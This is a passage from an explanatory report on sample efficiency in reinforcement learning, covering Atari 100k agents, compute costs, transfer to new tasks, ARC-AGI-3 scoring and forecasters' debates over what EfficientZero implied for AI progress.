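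The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because EfficientZero's 26 games are easier than the 57 in Dorner's series. BBF allows a closer comparison, since Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on 55 of the 57 games, with sticky actions. In mid-2023, about 100 months after DQN, BBF roughly matched DQN on these games with 1/500 of the data. This implies a doubling time of 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate for this score, or 14 months using the factor of 130 instead. The exact agreement is partly luck, since Dorner used medians without sticky actions and Schwarzer and colleagues used interquartile means. But on this evidence, the Atari trend continued at about its earlier pace until 2023.

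Scores at a fixed budget seem to have risen more slowly after 2021. On Atari 100k, the mean score rose from 0.443 for SimPLe in 2019 to 1.943 for EfficientZero in 2021, but only to 2.247 for BBF in 2023. The interquartile means of EfficientZero and BBF are almost equal.

Not all recent agents aim for the highest score. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 1.104, compared with 1.142 for STORM, both well below EfficientZero's score from 2021. But its agent is a single system that learns all 26 games, with half as many parameters as the 26 separate STORM models, so the agent's lower score is weak evidence about the best result possible in two hours per game. Extending Dorner's series properly would require knowing how many steps each new agent needs to reach an old score, but papers on this benchmark usually report the score at 100,000 steps.

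### Training times and hardware

EfficientZero trains for 100,000 steps in seven hours on four graphics processors, according to its paper. Schwarzer and colleagues report about 8.5 hours, with about 512 processor cores in addition to the four graphics processors. The difference in time may come from the 20,000 extra updates that EfficientZero makes after it stops playing, which would bring the total to 8.4 hours at the same speed.

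*SpeedyZero* describes a version of EfficientZero that spreads the work over many processors and trains on larger batches. It adds two techniques to prevent the instability that larger batches can cause. This version reaches human-level scores in 35 minutes, 14.5 times as fast as EfficientZero.

Lu and colleagues measured the training time of five agents with world models on a single RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The table shows their results alongside the others. IRIS, which Schwarzer and colleagues include in their comparison, also trains inside a learned world model.

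| Agent | Training time per game | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 7 hours | Four graphics processors | Ye and colleagues |
| SpeedyZero | 35 minutes, for 300,000 samples | Distributed system | *SpeedyZero* |
| BBF | 10 hours | Half an A100 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| SR-SPR | 24 hours | A quarter of an A100 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| IRIS | One week | Half an A100 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
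| DreamerV3 | 4 to 4.5 hours | One RTX 3090 | Lu and colleagues |
| STORM | 5 to 5.5 hours | One RTX 3090 | Lu and colleagues |
| TWISTER | 10 to 11 hours | One RTX 3090 | Lu and colleagues |
| Simulus | 23 to 25 hours | One RTX 3090 | Lu and colleagues |
| DIAMOND | 145 to 150 hours | One RTX 3090 | Lu and colleagues |

The A100 is a data-centre processor, so an hour on it isn't equivalent to an hour on an RTX 3090. On the RTX 3090, DIAMOND took more than 30 times as long as DreamerV3 for the same amount of play, because it generates every imagined screen in pixels. The extra time didn't reliably lead to a higher score. In Lu and colleagues' runs of Pong, STORM scored almost as high as DIAMOND after about a thirtieth of the training time, though DreamerV3, which used the least computation of the five, scored far lower than both.

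BBF used half of an A100 for ten hours, or five processor-hours, while EfficientZero used at least 28. Schwarzer and colleagues converted the times to a common processor and estimated that BBF needs at most a quarter of EfficientZero's computation for a similar average score. BBF runs much larger networks than EfficientZero, but it doesn't search.

SpeedyZero's 35-minute run saves waiting time but not necessarily computation, because spreading a job over more processors shortens it even if the total work stays the same or grows. If its 300,000 samples are environment steps, SpeedyZero also used three times as much play as Atari 100k allows.

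DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million Atari frames. Dorner calculates that MuZero processed 1,900 times as many frames per second as DQN, but it ran on 64 specialised chips, so most of the speed-up came from more and faster hardware.

### Why reusing data costs computation

The computation an agent uses in training is roughly

C = D · (c_play + ρ · c_update)

where D is the number of environment steps, c_play the cost of choosing and carrying out one action, ρ the replay ratio and c_update the cost of one learning update. An agent can learn from fewer steps by raising ρ, by making each update more expensive or both. Total computation then falls only if D shrinks by a larger factor than the cost per step grows.

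Dorner reports that Kielak's retuned version of Rainbow did 32 times as much computation per sample as the standard version, and that retuning of this kind improved sample efficiency by a little more than ten times. If the two figures describe the same comparison, the retuned version needed about a tenth of the data to reach a given score but up to three times the computation.

EfficientZero's 500-fold reduction in game play relative to DQN also shrinks to about 13-fold when measured in transitions sampled for training. DQN made one update on 32 transitions for every four steps, so it trained on 400 million sampled transitions over 50 million steps. EfficientZero trains on about 31 million.

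EfficientZero also does much more computation on each transition. To train on an old position, it normally runs one new search for the policy target and another for the value target, with 50 simulations in each. These searches make about 3 billion calls to its world model, counting only the first position of each stretch it trains on. Choosing its 100,000 moves, with 50 simulations each, takes 5 million calls. Rerunning searches on old data therefore takes at least 600 times as many model calls as playing. Ye and colleagues identify this step as the main bottleneck and note that the off-policy correction doubles the computation it requires.

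Total training time fell from 228 GPU-hours for DQN to 28 for EfficientZero, a factor of about eight. Processors became much faster in the six years between the two papers, so better methods may account for little of that drop. A 500-fold reduction in samples may therefore have come with little or no reduction in computation.

Comparing agents on the same amount of data gives stronger evidence of headroom in computation. BBF's advantage over EfficientZero is one example. Another is *ReZero* (2024), which keeps the search but reruns it over the whole memory at intervals, instead of for every batch. It also works backwards through each game, so that the search at each position can reuse the result from the position after it. On most of the games tested, it was two to four times faster than MuZero-type agents over 100,000 steps, with similar or better scores. This speedup is useful but far smaller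 than a factor of 500.

### When the trade pays

Whether it makes sense to use more computation to save data depends on how much time or money each step takes. A single Atari simulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, according to Dorner. At that rate, EfficientZero's 400,000 frames take about a minute to generate and DQN's 200 million take about nine hours. EfficientZero therefore saves about nine hours of simulation on one simulator, but its training takes seven hours on four graphics processors and hundreds of processor cores. This would not be worthwhile for someone who only wanted a good Atari player. Researchers use the benchmark because it is an easy way to study learning from little data.

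For a robot, by contrast, the saving in samples is worth the extra computation. A robot that acted as often as an Atari agent would need 38.6 days of continuous operation to collect DQN's 50 million steps, and less than two hours to collect EfficientZero's 100,000. Those weeks would wear the robot and risk damaging it, and people would have to reset it after failures. A day of processor time is cheap by comparison, and developers can run the computation overnight while the robot is idle.

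Data used in development matters more for robots than for games. If engineers have to try dozens of settings on the real robot, the two hours for the final run are a small part of the total. Dorner suggests tuning in simulation instead, but this works only if settings that are good in the simulator are also good on the robot.

In medicine, a step may be a treatment decision for a patient, so samples are scarce whatever the budget, and trying actions at random, as DQN did at the start of training, would be unacceptable. Using more computation to reduce the number of samples is clearly worthwhile, but an agent would often have to learn from records of past treatment. Dorner expects progress in that setting to be slower than the Atari trend, because part of the gain in sample efficiency came from better exploration, which doesn't help an agent that can't choose what data to collect.

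## Tests on new and open-ended tasks

Samples are scarcest in robotics and medicine, but EfficientZero and BBF achieved their scores in Atari games, where samples are easy to collect. Their efficiency could carry over to other tasks in three ways. In *retraining*, the same algorithm starts from random weights on a different task and is efficient there too. In *reuse*, weights learned on some tasks help the agent do better, or learn from fewer steps, on new ones. In the third, the algorithm stays efficient outside the simulator, where nobody can run many copies of the task at once, compute an exact reward or restart after every failure.

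Retraining is the easiest to demonstrate, but it does the least for the headroom argument because an agent that starts from scratch pays for every task in full. Suppose a task takes D steps from scratch, pretraining on other tasks takes D₀ steps, and a pretrained agent then needs d steps for each new task. Over n new tasks, reuse takes less data only if

D₀ + n·d < n·D

so n has to exceed D₀/(D − d). Language models have an enormous D₀, but their developers spread it over an enormous number of tasks. An agent that learned Asterix in two hours and then needed another two hours for Breakout would have a D₀ of zero and no saving from reuse.

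### Craftax

DreamerV3 provides the broadest evidence that one algorithm can be retrained for new tasks, since it used the same learning settings on more than 150 tasks. Craftax-classic is a more demanding test than most Atari games because the player must explore and plan over many steps to survive in a two-dimensional open world, much of it out of view. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, trained an agent on it for one million steps, ten times the Atari 100k budget. The agent earned 67.42% of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for humans.

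The researchers began with a strong model-free agent, which uses a convolutional network to read the screen and a recurrent network to remember what it has seen. They then added a transformer world model and made three changes to the usual method. The policy trains on both real and imagined play, whereas DreamerV3's policy trains only on imagined play. The world model receives the screen as a set of small patches, each encoded by its nearest match among patches already stored. It also predicts all the patches of the next screen jointly.

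This is good evidence that a model-based agent can be efficient on a long, exploratory game, but weaker evidence that one algorithm is efficient everywhere, because Dedieu and colleagues designed their agent with this benchmark's step limit in mind. Part of the 14-point lead over DreamerV3 may come from fitting the agent to the game. The lead over humans is only 2.4 points and, like the Atari reference, is based on average scores rather than on how quickly people and agents learn.

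### One network for many games

Zhang and colleagues' Mixture-of-World Models used a single agent for all 26 games and scored 110.4% of the human reference, nearly matching 26 separate STORM models. When Zhang and colleagues trained one STORM model on all 26 games at once, with a label for the current game, it failed to learn. Giving it separate image encoders didn't fix this, and its predictions of the next state remained much worse.

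Zhang and colleagues' solution was to divide the network. In a warm-up phase, all the games share one image encoder. The researchers then compare the weight changes that training on each game would produce, group the games whose changes point in similar directions, and give each group its own encoder, reward predictor and critic. To predict the next state, a router picks a few expert transformers from a larger set, and another transformer, shared by all games, combines their outputs. The router chooses experts based on the game rather than the moment, so that each expert receives whole stretches of play.

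The shared agent is half the size of the 26 STORM models combined, but it needs just as much play, at 100,000 steps in each game. If practice in one game had taught the network something useful about another, the shared agent should have beaten the separate ones with the same number of steps per game, but it scored slightly lower. Its smaller size may have hidden some benefit of training on many games. Zhang and colleagues also tested it only on games it had trained on. Its router relies on a learned code for each of the 26 games, so a new game would have no code until the agent had trained on it.

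They also tested the design on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent, which worked from images, succeeded in 74.5% of attempts after 300,000 steps per task, or 15 million in total. The best earlier method in their comparison, which received exact measurements instead of images, reached 72.9% after 100 million steps. This comparison may overstate the saving, because the new agent had 500 steps to finish each attempt and the older method had 150.

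Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, tested whether enlarging a world model gets more out of the same data. Kim trained transformers of 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters, to predict what came next in the 26 games, using a fixed set of 100,000 recorded steps from each. When models were trained on a single game, larger ones predicted held-out play better in 12 games and worse in six, including Alien and Breakout. In six others, such as Freeway, a small model was already good enough. In Pong and Q\*bert, accuracy first fell with size and then recovered.

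A single model trained on all 26 games, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, behaved more predictably. Once it was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger improved its predictions or left them unchanged in every game. Training on data from other games seems to have kept it from overfitting any one game. But in the four games Kim shows, a model of the same size trained only on that game was always more accurate.

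Kim then trained policies entirely inside the world models and tested them in the real games. Their median score was 0.770, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that made the recordings. This score comes from 26 individual models, with the size chosen separately for each game, and not from the unified model, whose results appear just before it in the abstract.

Nor is 0.770 a sample-efficiency result in the usual Atari 100k sense. The expert had learned the games from hundreds of millions of steps. While recording, it followed the rule

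probability of a random action at step i = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

so the first moves were random and the last were almost all its own. Averaged over 100,000 steps, only about 9% of the actions were random. An ordinary Atari 100k agent has to find its own way to the later stages of a game, whereas these recordings already contained them. Kim chose this design on purpose, since random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Frostbite, and the aim was to measure the model and not exploration.

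Policies trained in Kim's frozen models did much better than those in Lu and colleagues' experiment, most of which collapsed. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data, because Lu and colleagues' models learned from agents that were still learning. A world model can evidently stand in for the game if it is trained on enough good play, plus some mistakes. But Kim's policies also took as many steps inside the model as the expert took in the real game, so the method moved the practice into the model without reducing the amount.

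### Unseen levels and unseen tasks

A direct test of reuse needs something the agent hasn't seen in training. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran two such tests on MuZero Reanalyze, the version of MuZero that reruns its search on old positions. The first test uses new layouts of a game with the same rules, and the second sets a new goal under the same physics.

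To test agents on new layouts, the researchers used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with program-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, 75 times the Atari 100k limit, and then played levels it had never seen. In the table, 1 is the highest possible score in every game.

| Agent | Mean score on unseen Procgen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with no model | 0.36 |
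| Q-learning that also learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs screens | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future states | 0.64 |

The Q-learning agent shares MuZero's code, network and replay, so this comparison is controlled in a way that comparisons between EfficientZero and BBF are not. Learning a model raised the score by 0.09 even without planning, and planning with the model added 0.05. Predicting future states, the main idea behind SPR and EfficientZero's consistency loss, added another 0.14. The contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real future screens from unrelated ones, worked almost as well. MuZero with the contrastive loss needed 10 million frames to match plain MuZero at 30 million. So on new levels too, most of the gain came from learning to predict, and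 a smaller part from planning.

Prediction helped more when the training data was more varied. With 10 training levels, the extra losses barely improved scores on new levels, but with 100 or more they improved them a lot. In Atari 100k, an agent is trained and tested on one fixed game, so the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring this effect. Methods that look equal on Atari could differ considerably on more varied tasks, so Atari scores are unreliable evidence of headroom and may overstate or understate it.

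Anand and colleagues used Meta-World to test agents on new goals. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks for 50 million steps, then attempted different tasks, first with no further training and then after 10 million steps of practice on them. The table gives success rates.

| Training tasks | Agent | On training tasks | On new tasks, no practice | On new tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
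| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero that also reconstructs screens | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero that also reconstructs screens | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero did far better than Q-learning on the new tasks but still failed roughly three-quarters or more of them. The extra prediction loss, which had helped a lot on new levels, made almost no difference. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues call weak positive transfer.

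Weak transfer saves data overall only if there are enough new tasks. If 50 million steps of pretraining had halved the 10 million steps of practice, saving 5 million steps per round of new tasks, the total number of steps would have been lower only after more than ten such rounds.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak result. The model's training data came from an agent pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. MuZero also learns to predict rewards and values, and may discard details that don't affect the old rewards but matter for the new ones. The network receives only 15 frames of history, which is little to identify a task from. Finally, an agent that can predict exactly how the arm moves still has to discover what earns a reward, and a world model doesn't shorten that search unless the agent uses it to explore. This last reason matters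 most for open-ended tasks, where the goal is often the hardest thing to discover.

### Changed colours and pretrained vision

A world model can fail when a familiar task changes even slightly. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The models learn from recordings and plan towards a goal without any reward. LeWM and PLDM learn everything from the recordings, while DINO-WM uses a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and learns only to predict how the encoder's features change.

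| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Changing the background colour cut the success rates of LeWM and PLDM by almost nine-tenths, even though it has no effect on how the block moves. DINO-WM lost little when the agent or the block changed colour, presumably because its encoder had already been trained on objects in many colours, but its success rate was much lower to begin with.

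In a separate test under conditions close to the training data, the three models succeeded in 94%, 78% and 92% of attempts. They had therefore learned to push the block, but they failed more often when conditions changed. Maes and colleagues found that the size of a model's prediction errors was only weakly related to whether its plan would succeed, so developers can't treat low error as a sign that a model is safe to plan with. TD-MPC2, a strong model-based agent when it collects its own data, succeeded in only 12% of attempts after learning from the same recordings. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings and predicted their results wrongly.

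Larger pretrained models might be less fragile. Zidan and colleagues cite Meta's V-JEPA 2 for planning robot actions, DeepMind's Genie for generating interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos for robots and other machines that act in the physical world as signs that large-scale pretraining can produce usable simulators. Sample efficiency then depends on d, the amount of interaction that a new task still requires after such pretraining. Dreamer 4 made accurate predictions with only 100 hours of recorded actions, which suggests that d could be small, but that experiment evaluated the predicted images, not success at a task.

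A small comparison of DINO-WM with other world models measured success rates. On Push-T, with the same training data, DINO-WM succeeded in 92% of attempts and LeWM in 94%, so DINO-WM's pretrained encoder brought no advantage. On OGB-Cube, a 3D task, DINO-WM succeeded in 86% of attempts, LeWM in 72% and PLDM in 62%. A policy that imitated expert recordings without a world model reached 84%. Pretrained vision therefore helped the world models on the harder scene, but DINO-WM did only slightly better than imitation.

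### Robots that learn without a simulator

*DayDreamer* (2022), the best-known test outside a simulator, ran Dreamer, the family of agents that includes DreamerV3, on four physical robots, with the same settings on each and no simulated practice. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. A wheeled robot learned to drive to a goal from camera images alone, even though a single image didn't always show which way it was facing.

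The four-legged robot learned without resets, one of the main conveniences of a simulator. When it fell, it could learn to recover from that position. Training on the real machine also avoids transferring a policy from a simulator to a robot, where differences in friction, weight or timing can make the policy fail. Zidan and colleagues still count this transfer among the persistent challenges for world models.

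An hour of practice is about half the playing time of Atari 100k, so world models can be sample-efficient outside video games too. But each robot learned its own task from scratch, so the evidence concerns retraining, and there is no sign that the walking robot knew anything useful about picking up objects. Dreamer also learns from rewards, so its developers had to find a way to score walking from moment to moment. This is easier for walking and driving to a goal because progress is visible almost immediately. A useful reward is much harder to define for a task such as tidying a kitchen, and an hour of practice may include no successes to learn from.

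### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players must work out the goal themselves. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each has several levels, with later levels combining rules from earlier ones. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private.

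The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people took on their first attempt. For each game, ten members of the public played, and the baseline h for a level is the action count of the upper-median player among those who finished it. If the agent finishes the level in a actions, its score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because the efficiency ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The Foundation stops an agent after five times the human median number of actions, when finishing the level earns only about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

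The levels of a game then count in proportion to their number, so level 5 is worth five times as much as level 1:

game score = Σ l·S_l / Σ l

and the result can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. The final score is the average over all games.

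ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning, calls to software tools or internal retries, so it measures sample efficiency in the strict sense. Its human standard is better than that of Atari 100k because it compares agents with people's first attempts, level by level. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who played it solved it completely, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people, not necessarily all, solved each one.

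Agents can earn the same score in quite different ways. An agent that scored 60% might have taken about 1.29 times as many actions as the human baseline on every level, or it might have matched that baseline on most levels and failed the rest.

The Foundation gives every model in its official ranking the same short prompt and no harness (software built around a model to supply tools or strategies). When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.50% under these conditions. Agents running on newer models have since scored far higher, at least on the public games and with extra software.

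### Why a learner from scratch would struggle

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) surveys the main approaches to ARC-AGI-3. They include language models that write code, systems that map the states they have visited, and teams of agents with separate roles. None of these approaches trains a neural world model from scratch on its own play, as EfficientZero and DreamerV3 do.

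Such an entry would be unlikely to do well under the action limits. One level of a published game takes people about 50 actions, so an agent would have around 250 before the Foundation stopped it. EfficientZero uses 400 times as many on a single Atari game. The Foundation also found that random play for up to a million steps, ten times the Atari 100k budget, didn't solve any level after the introductory one. An agent that explores at random until it finds a reward would therefore find none on those levels. Its world model might learn how the pieces move, but it would have no reward from which to learn the goal, as in Deep Sea, where DreamerV3 scored zero.

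A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train one agent on all of them, in the hope that it learns new ones quickly. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from the official ranking, since it wants to measure how a system copes with a kind of task that its designers did not prepare it for. The distinction between overfitting and legitimate learning is less clear when the question is headroom, because any learner acquires useful general knowledge by training on related tasks, and people bring a lifetime of such knowledge to the games.

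Language models may also have been trained on similar tasks. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning included the correct colours for the numbers in the grids, though the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or the benchmark. The Foundation concludes that the model was trained on a lot of such data. For this reason, it deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones.

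### World models written by language models

Language-model agents use world models in ARC-AGI-3 that they write during the game. In Rodionov's earlier paper (2026), *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 starts each game with an empty workspace and writes a Python program that simulates the game. It checks the program against everything it has observed, simplifies it, and tests plans in it before making a move. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games, and its average score was 58.12%.

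This agent is model-based, but it learns differently from EfficientZero. A neural world model needs many examples to adjust its weights, while an agent can write a rule such as "blocks stop at walls" into a program after one or two observations. EMPA learned quickly for the same reason, but it wrote its theories in a language people had designed for such games. GPT-5.5 writes ordinary Python and learned to propose sensible rules in pretraining.

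Rodionov's later study tested whether the program was responsible for the result. It compared four versions of the agent, each of which could run code whenever it liked:

- one that keeps its theory of the game as text
- one that must also keep a working simulation in code
- one that must, in addition, simplify the simulation regularly
- one that must also reproduce every recorded observation exactly, with software to check this

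Each of the four versions played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort. All scored higher with the better model and with more effort, and these gains were often larger than the differences between versions. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the one that only added a simulation. The version with exact checking came first in every setting, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources.

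With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with exact checking completed every public level at about 99% efficiency. At the highest effort, the text version also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An explicit simulation therefore helped the weaker models, mostly when the agent had to check it against the evidence, but the strongest model did not need one.

These results are on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and were available before GPT-5.6 Sol appeared. Rodionov claims only that the agents have saturated this set. The Foundation has shown that public scores can be misleading. A harness that other researchers had built around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Rodionov also describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which found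 that the models sometimes finished an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

As with the Gemini agents in Minecraft, the most sample-efficient players of these games are large pretrained models, whose weights change little or not at all while they play. The score depends only on their moves, so it doesn't count their pretraining or their long reasoning between moves. The Foundation puts the cost of testing one such model on the full set at tens of thousands of dollars. Entries to its competition on hidden games must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours.

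## What forecasters inferred from the results

EfficientZero changed some people's expectations about AI well before language models could play unfamiliar games with so few actions. When it appeared in late 2021, many forecasters saw poor data efficiency as deep learning's main weakness. One common view was that researchers had spent decades trying to make machines learn from as little experience as people do, and would probably need decades more.

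### The strong reading

On the forum LessWrong, several readers thought EfficientZero refuted that view. One argued that poor sample efficiency had been among the strongest reasons to think deep learning was not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly what people can. If so, AGI might need fewer new ideas than it had seemed to. Another noted that EfficientZero's changes were simple and suspected that nobody had been trying very hard. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, found the result concerning because the agent matched people after two hours of play, with about a day of processor time and no experience of other games.

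The essay *EfficientZero* argues that many useful changes to reinforcement learning methods probably remain to be found. One paper had found three such changes to a leading method, none of them a large step from what researchers already knew, which would be surprising if they were rare. The essay treats the paper as moderate to strong evidence that reinforcement learning was nowhere near the best performance possible even without a conceptual breakthrough.

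This inference depends on the paper being typical, but readers mostly hear about projects that worked. The three changes were also not fully independent, because two of them helped much less without the consistency loss.

One commenter extrapolated to tasks that take people years. Two hours of Atari is about a thousand clips of seven seconds each. If a much longer task also needs a thousand examples, and each example lasts 20,000 hours, the agent needs 20 million hours of experience, or ten million times as much as EfficientZero. EfficientZero trained for about a day on hardware worth roughly $10,000. A developer who spent $10 billion in 2030, on hardware 100 times cheaper for the same computation, and trained for 100 days would have

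10⁶ × 10² × 10² = 10¹⁰

times as much computation. That would pay for the extra experience and for a network 1,000 times as large. The commenter concluded that AI might learn very long tasks by about 2030, rather than in 2040 or 2050.

The weak point is the assumption that a thousand examples would still be enough if each were ten million times longer. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows steeply with task length. Real tasks have more structure than that, but success on seven-second clips is little evidence of how much more. Another commenter objected that for many valuable tasks the relevant experience isn't recorded anywhere. A finished essay doesn't include the thinking that produced it, so a model trained on essays may learn their conclusions without learning how to reach new ones.

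*Misc questions about EfficientZero*, a December 2021 LessWrong post, suggests that the design would "probably keep scaling to superintelligence" with enough resources. It adds that this is probably true of many designs and means little in practice, because nobody has unlimited computing power.

### Practice inside the model

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what the brain's learning methods imply for AI, doubted that EfficientZero's two hours of Atari play was the right number to compare with people. He imagined someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes to learn the rules, then plays against himself in his head for 8,000 years. That person is good at chess after 15 minutes only in the sense that EfficientZero is good at Atari after two hours.

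Byrnes's figure is exaggerated, but the point holds. EfficientZero called its world model roughly 3 billion times, which at 15 steps a second is a little over six years of imagined play, or 30,000 imagined steps for each real one.

Gwern replied that the goal is to win, and that if people can't learn efficiently from imagined games, that is a human limitation. Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows how much people rehearse without noticing, for example when they dream about Tetris or solve a problem after a break. Byrnes agreed that EfficientZero's method is valuable where real experience is expensive, as in robotics, but said he had been using sample efficiency as a clue to how AI differs from the brain.

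Gwern's reply is a good defence of headroom in data but not in computation, because the agent has to compute every imagined step.

A related objection was that EfficientZero plans one action at a time, whereas a person who decides to go out and buy cucumbers doesn't plan each of the millions of muscle movements involved. EfficientZero also trains its model on predictions five steps ahead, which is a third of a second of play. On this view, the agent still relies on brute force, but in imagined play, which the benchmark doesn't count. The problem remains in later agents such as DreamerV3, whose rollouts in Minecraft also cover less than a second.

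In the same discussions, people wondered why nobody had combined this kind of search with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. EfficientZero's search was practical because its network was tiny, and the same search would take far more compute with a large model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens (pieces of text), or 10¹² operations per token. One commenter assumed a million simulated steps per token, which would raise this to 10¹⁸. At EfficientZero's actual rate of about 30,000 model calls per real step, the figure would be 3 × 10¹⁶, still 30,000 times the original.

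### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the question of jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether AI would progress gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected steady progress in any field where many people are working, and expected many people to work in any field worth a lot of money. On 3 and 4 November 2021, they discussed whether EfficientZero contradicted this expectation. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

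The forecasters first had to work out how much EfficientZero had improved on earlier agents. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, noted that its scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky said a ratio of scores was meaningless and that they needed to know how many times as many frames the previous best agent would have needed to match it. Shah warned that Atari agents often stop improving, which makes that number hard to measure. They settled on Gwern's guess of about four, though Christiano suspected the true figure was higher.

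Christiano guessed that the best agents had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find EfficientZero's further fourfold gain shocking. His guesses imply a 32-fold gain over three years, whereas the Atari doubling times that Dorner measured, 10 to 18 months, would give a four- to 12-fold gain over the same period. EfficientZero stands out more against the measured trend than against Christiano's estimate. However, researchers had only recently begun to aim for very small sample budgets, and faster progress is normal at that stage. At the time, Dorner thought the result was somewhat more progress than expected for that year but not extremely off trend.

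Christiano's main reply was that the benchmark was neglected. MuZero's developers had not optimised it for tiny amounts of data, and the previous record belonged to SPR, from a much smaller academic group. Christiano thought that simply adding SPR's predictive training to MuZero's search would have beaten that record. Beth Barnes, another participant, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried the consistency loss, an idea that seemed obvious to her and that people had discussed since about 2018.

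Yudkowsky answered that the same could happen with AGI. If an obvious idea could go unused for years in a field that DeepMind cared about, the research that leads to AGI might also be in an area that few people had worked on and where large gains remained. Richard Ngo added that DeepMind considered both Atari and sample efficiency important for AGI, so its lack of effort on this benchmark was evidence against Christiano's model. Christiano doubted that DeepMind saw learning Atari games in two hours as an important problem, and he thought it had little to do with how humans learn games quickly or with anything of economic value.

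He accepted that his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research. He estimated that EfficientZero's problem was more than 1,000 times as neglected as anything close to transformative AI would be. He also said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making deep reinforcement learning work for robots.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a single case can show. Christiano said he might have given an event like this a 10% chance, and that an opponent gains little by pointing to such events without also counting the times they predicted one and it didn't happen. Suppose that in each field and year he gives a jump a 10% chance and a rival forecaster gives it 20%. One jump then doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and each case without a jump lowers them by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so about six cases without a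 jump cancel out one jump. To settle the disagreement this way, they would have to choose the cases beforehand. Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on future results, but Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event for which Christiano's view implied a firm prediction.

The exchange shows that EfficientZero is weak evidence about jumps in general. It is better evidence for headroom, because Christiano's explanation assumes that an easy improvement was available and nobody had yet made the effort to find it. His explanation also implies that there is less headroom in crowded fields such as language modeling, which receives far more effort than Atari agents.

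### How the forecasts turned out

The essay *EfficientZero* predicted that sample efficiency would improve by at least 25% near the start of a period from six to 24 months after publication, and by at least 100% near the end. A little over a year after publication, its author judged the first prediction wrong because the EfficientZero agent still held the Atari 100k record.

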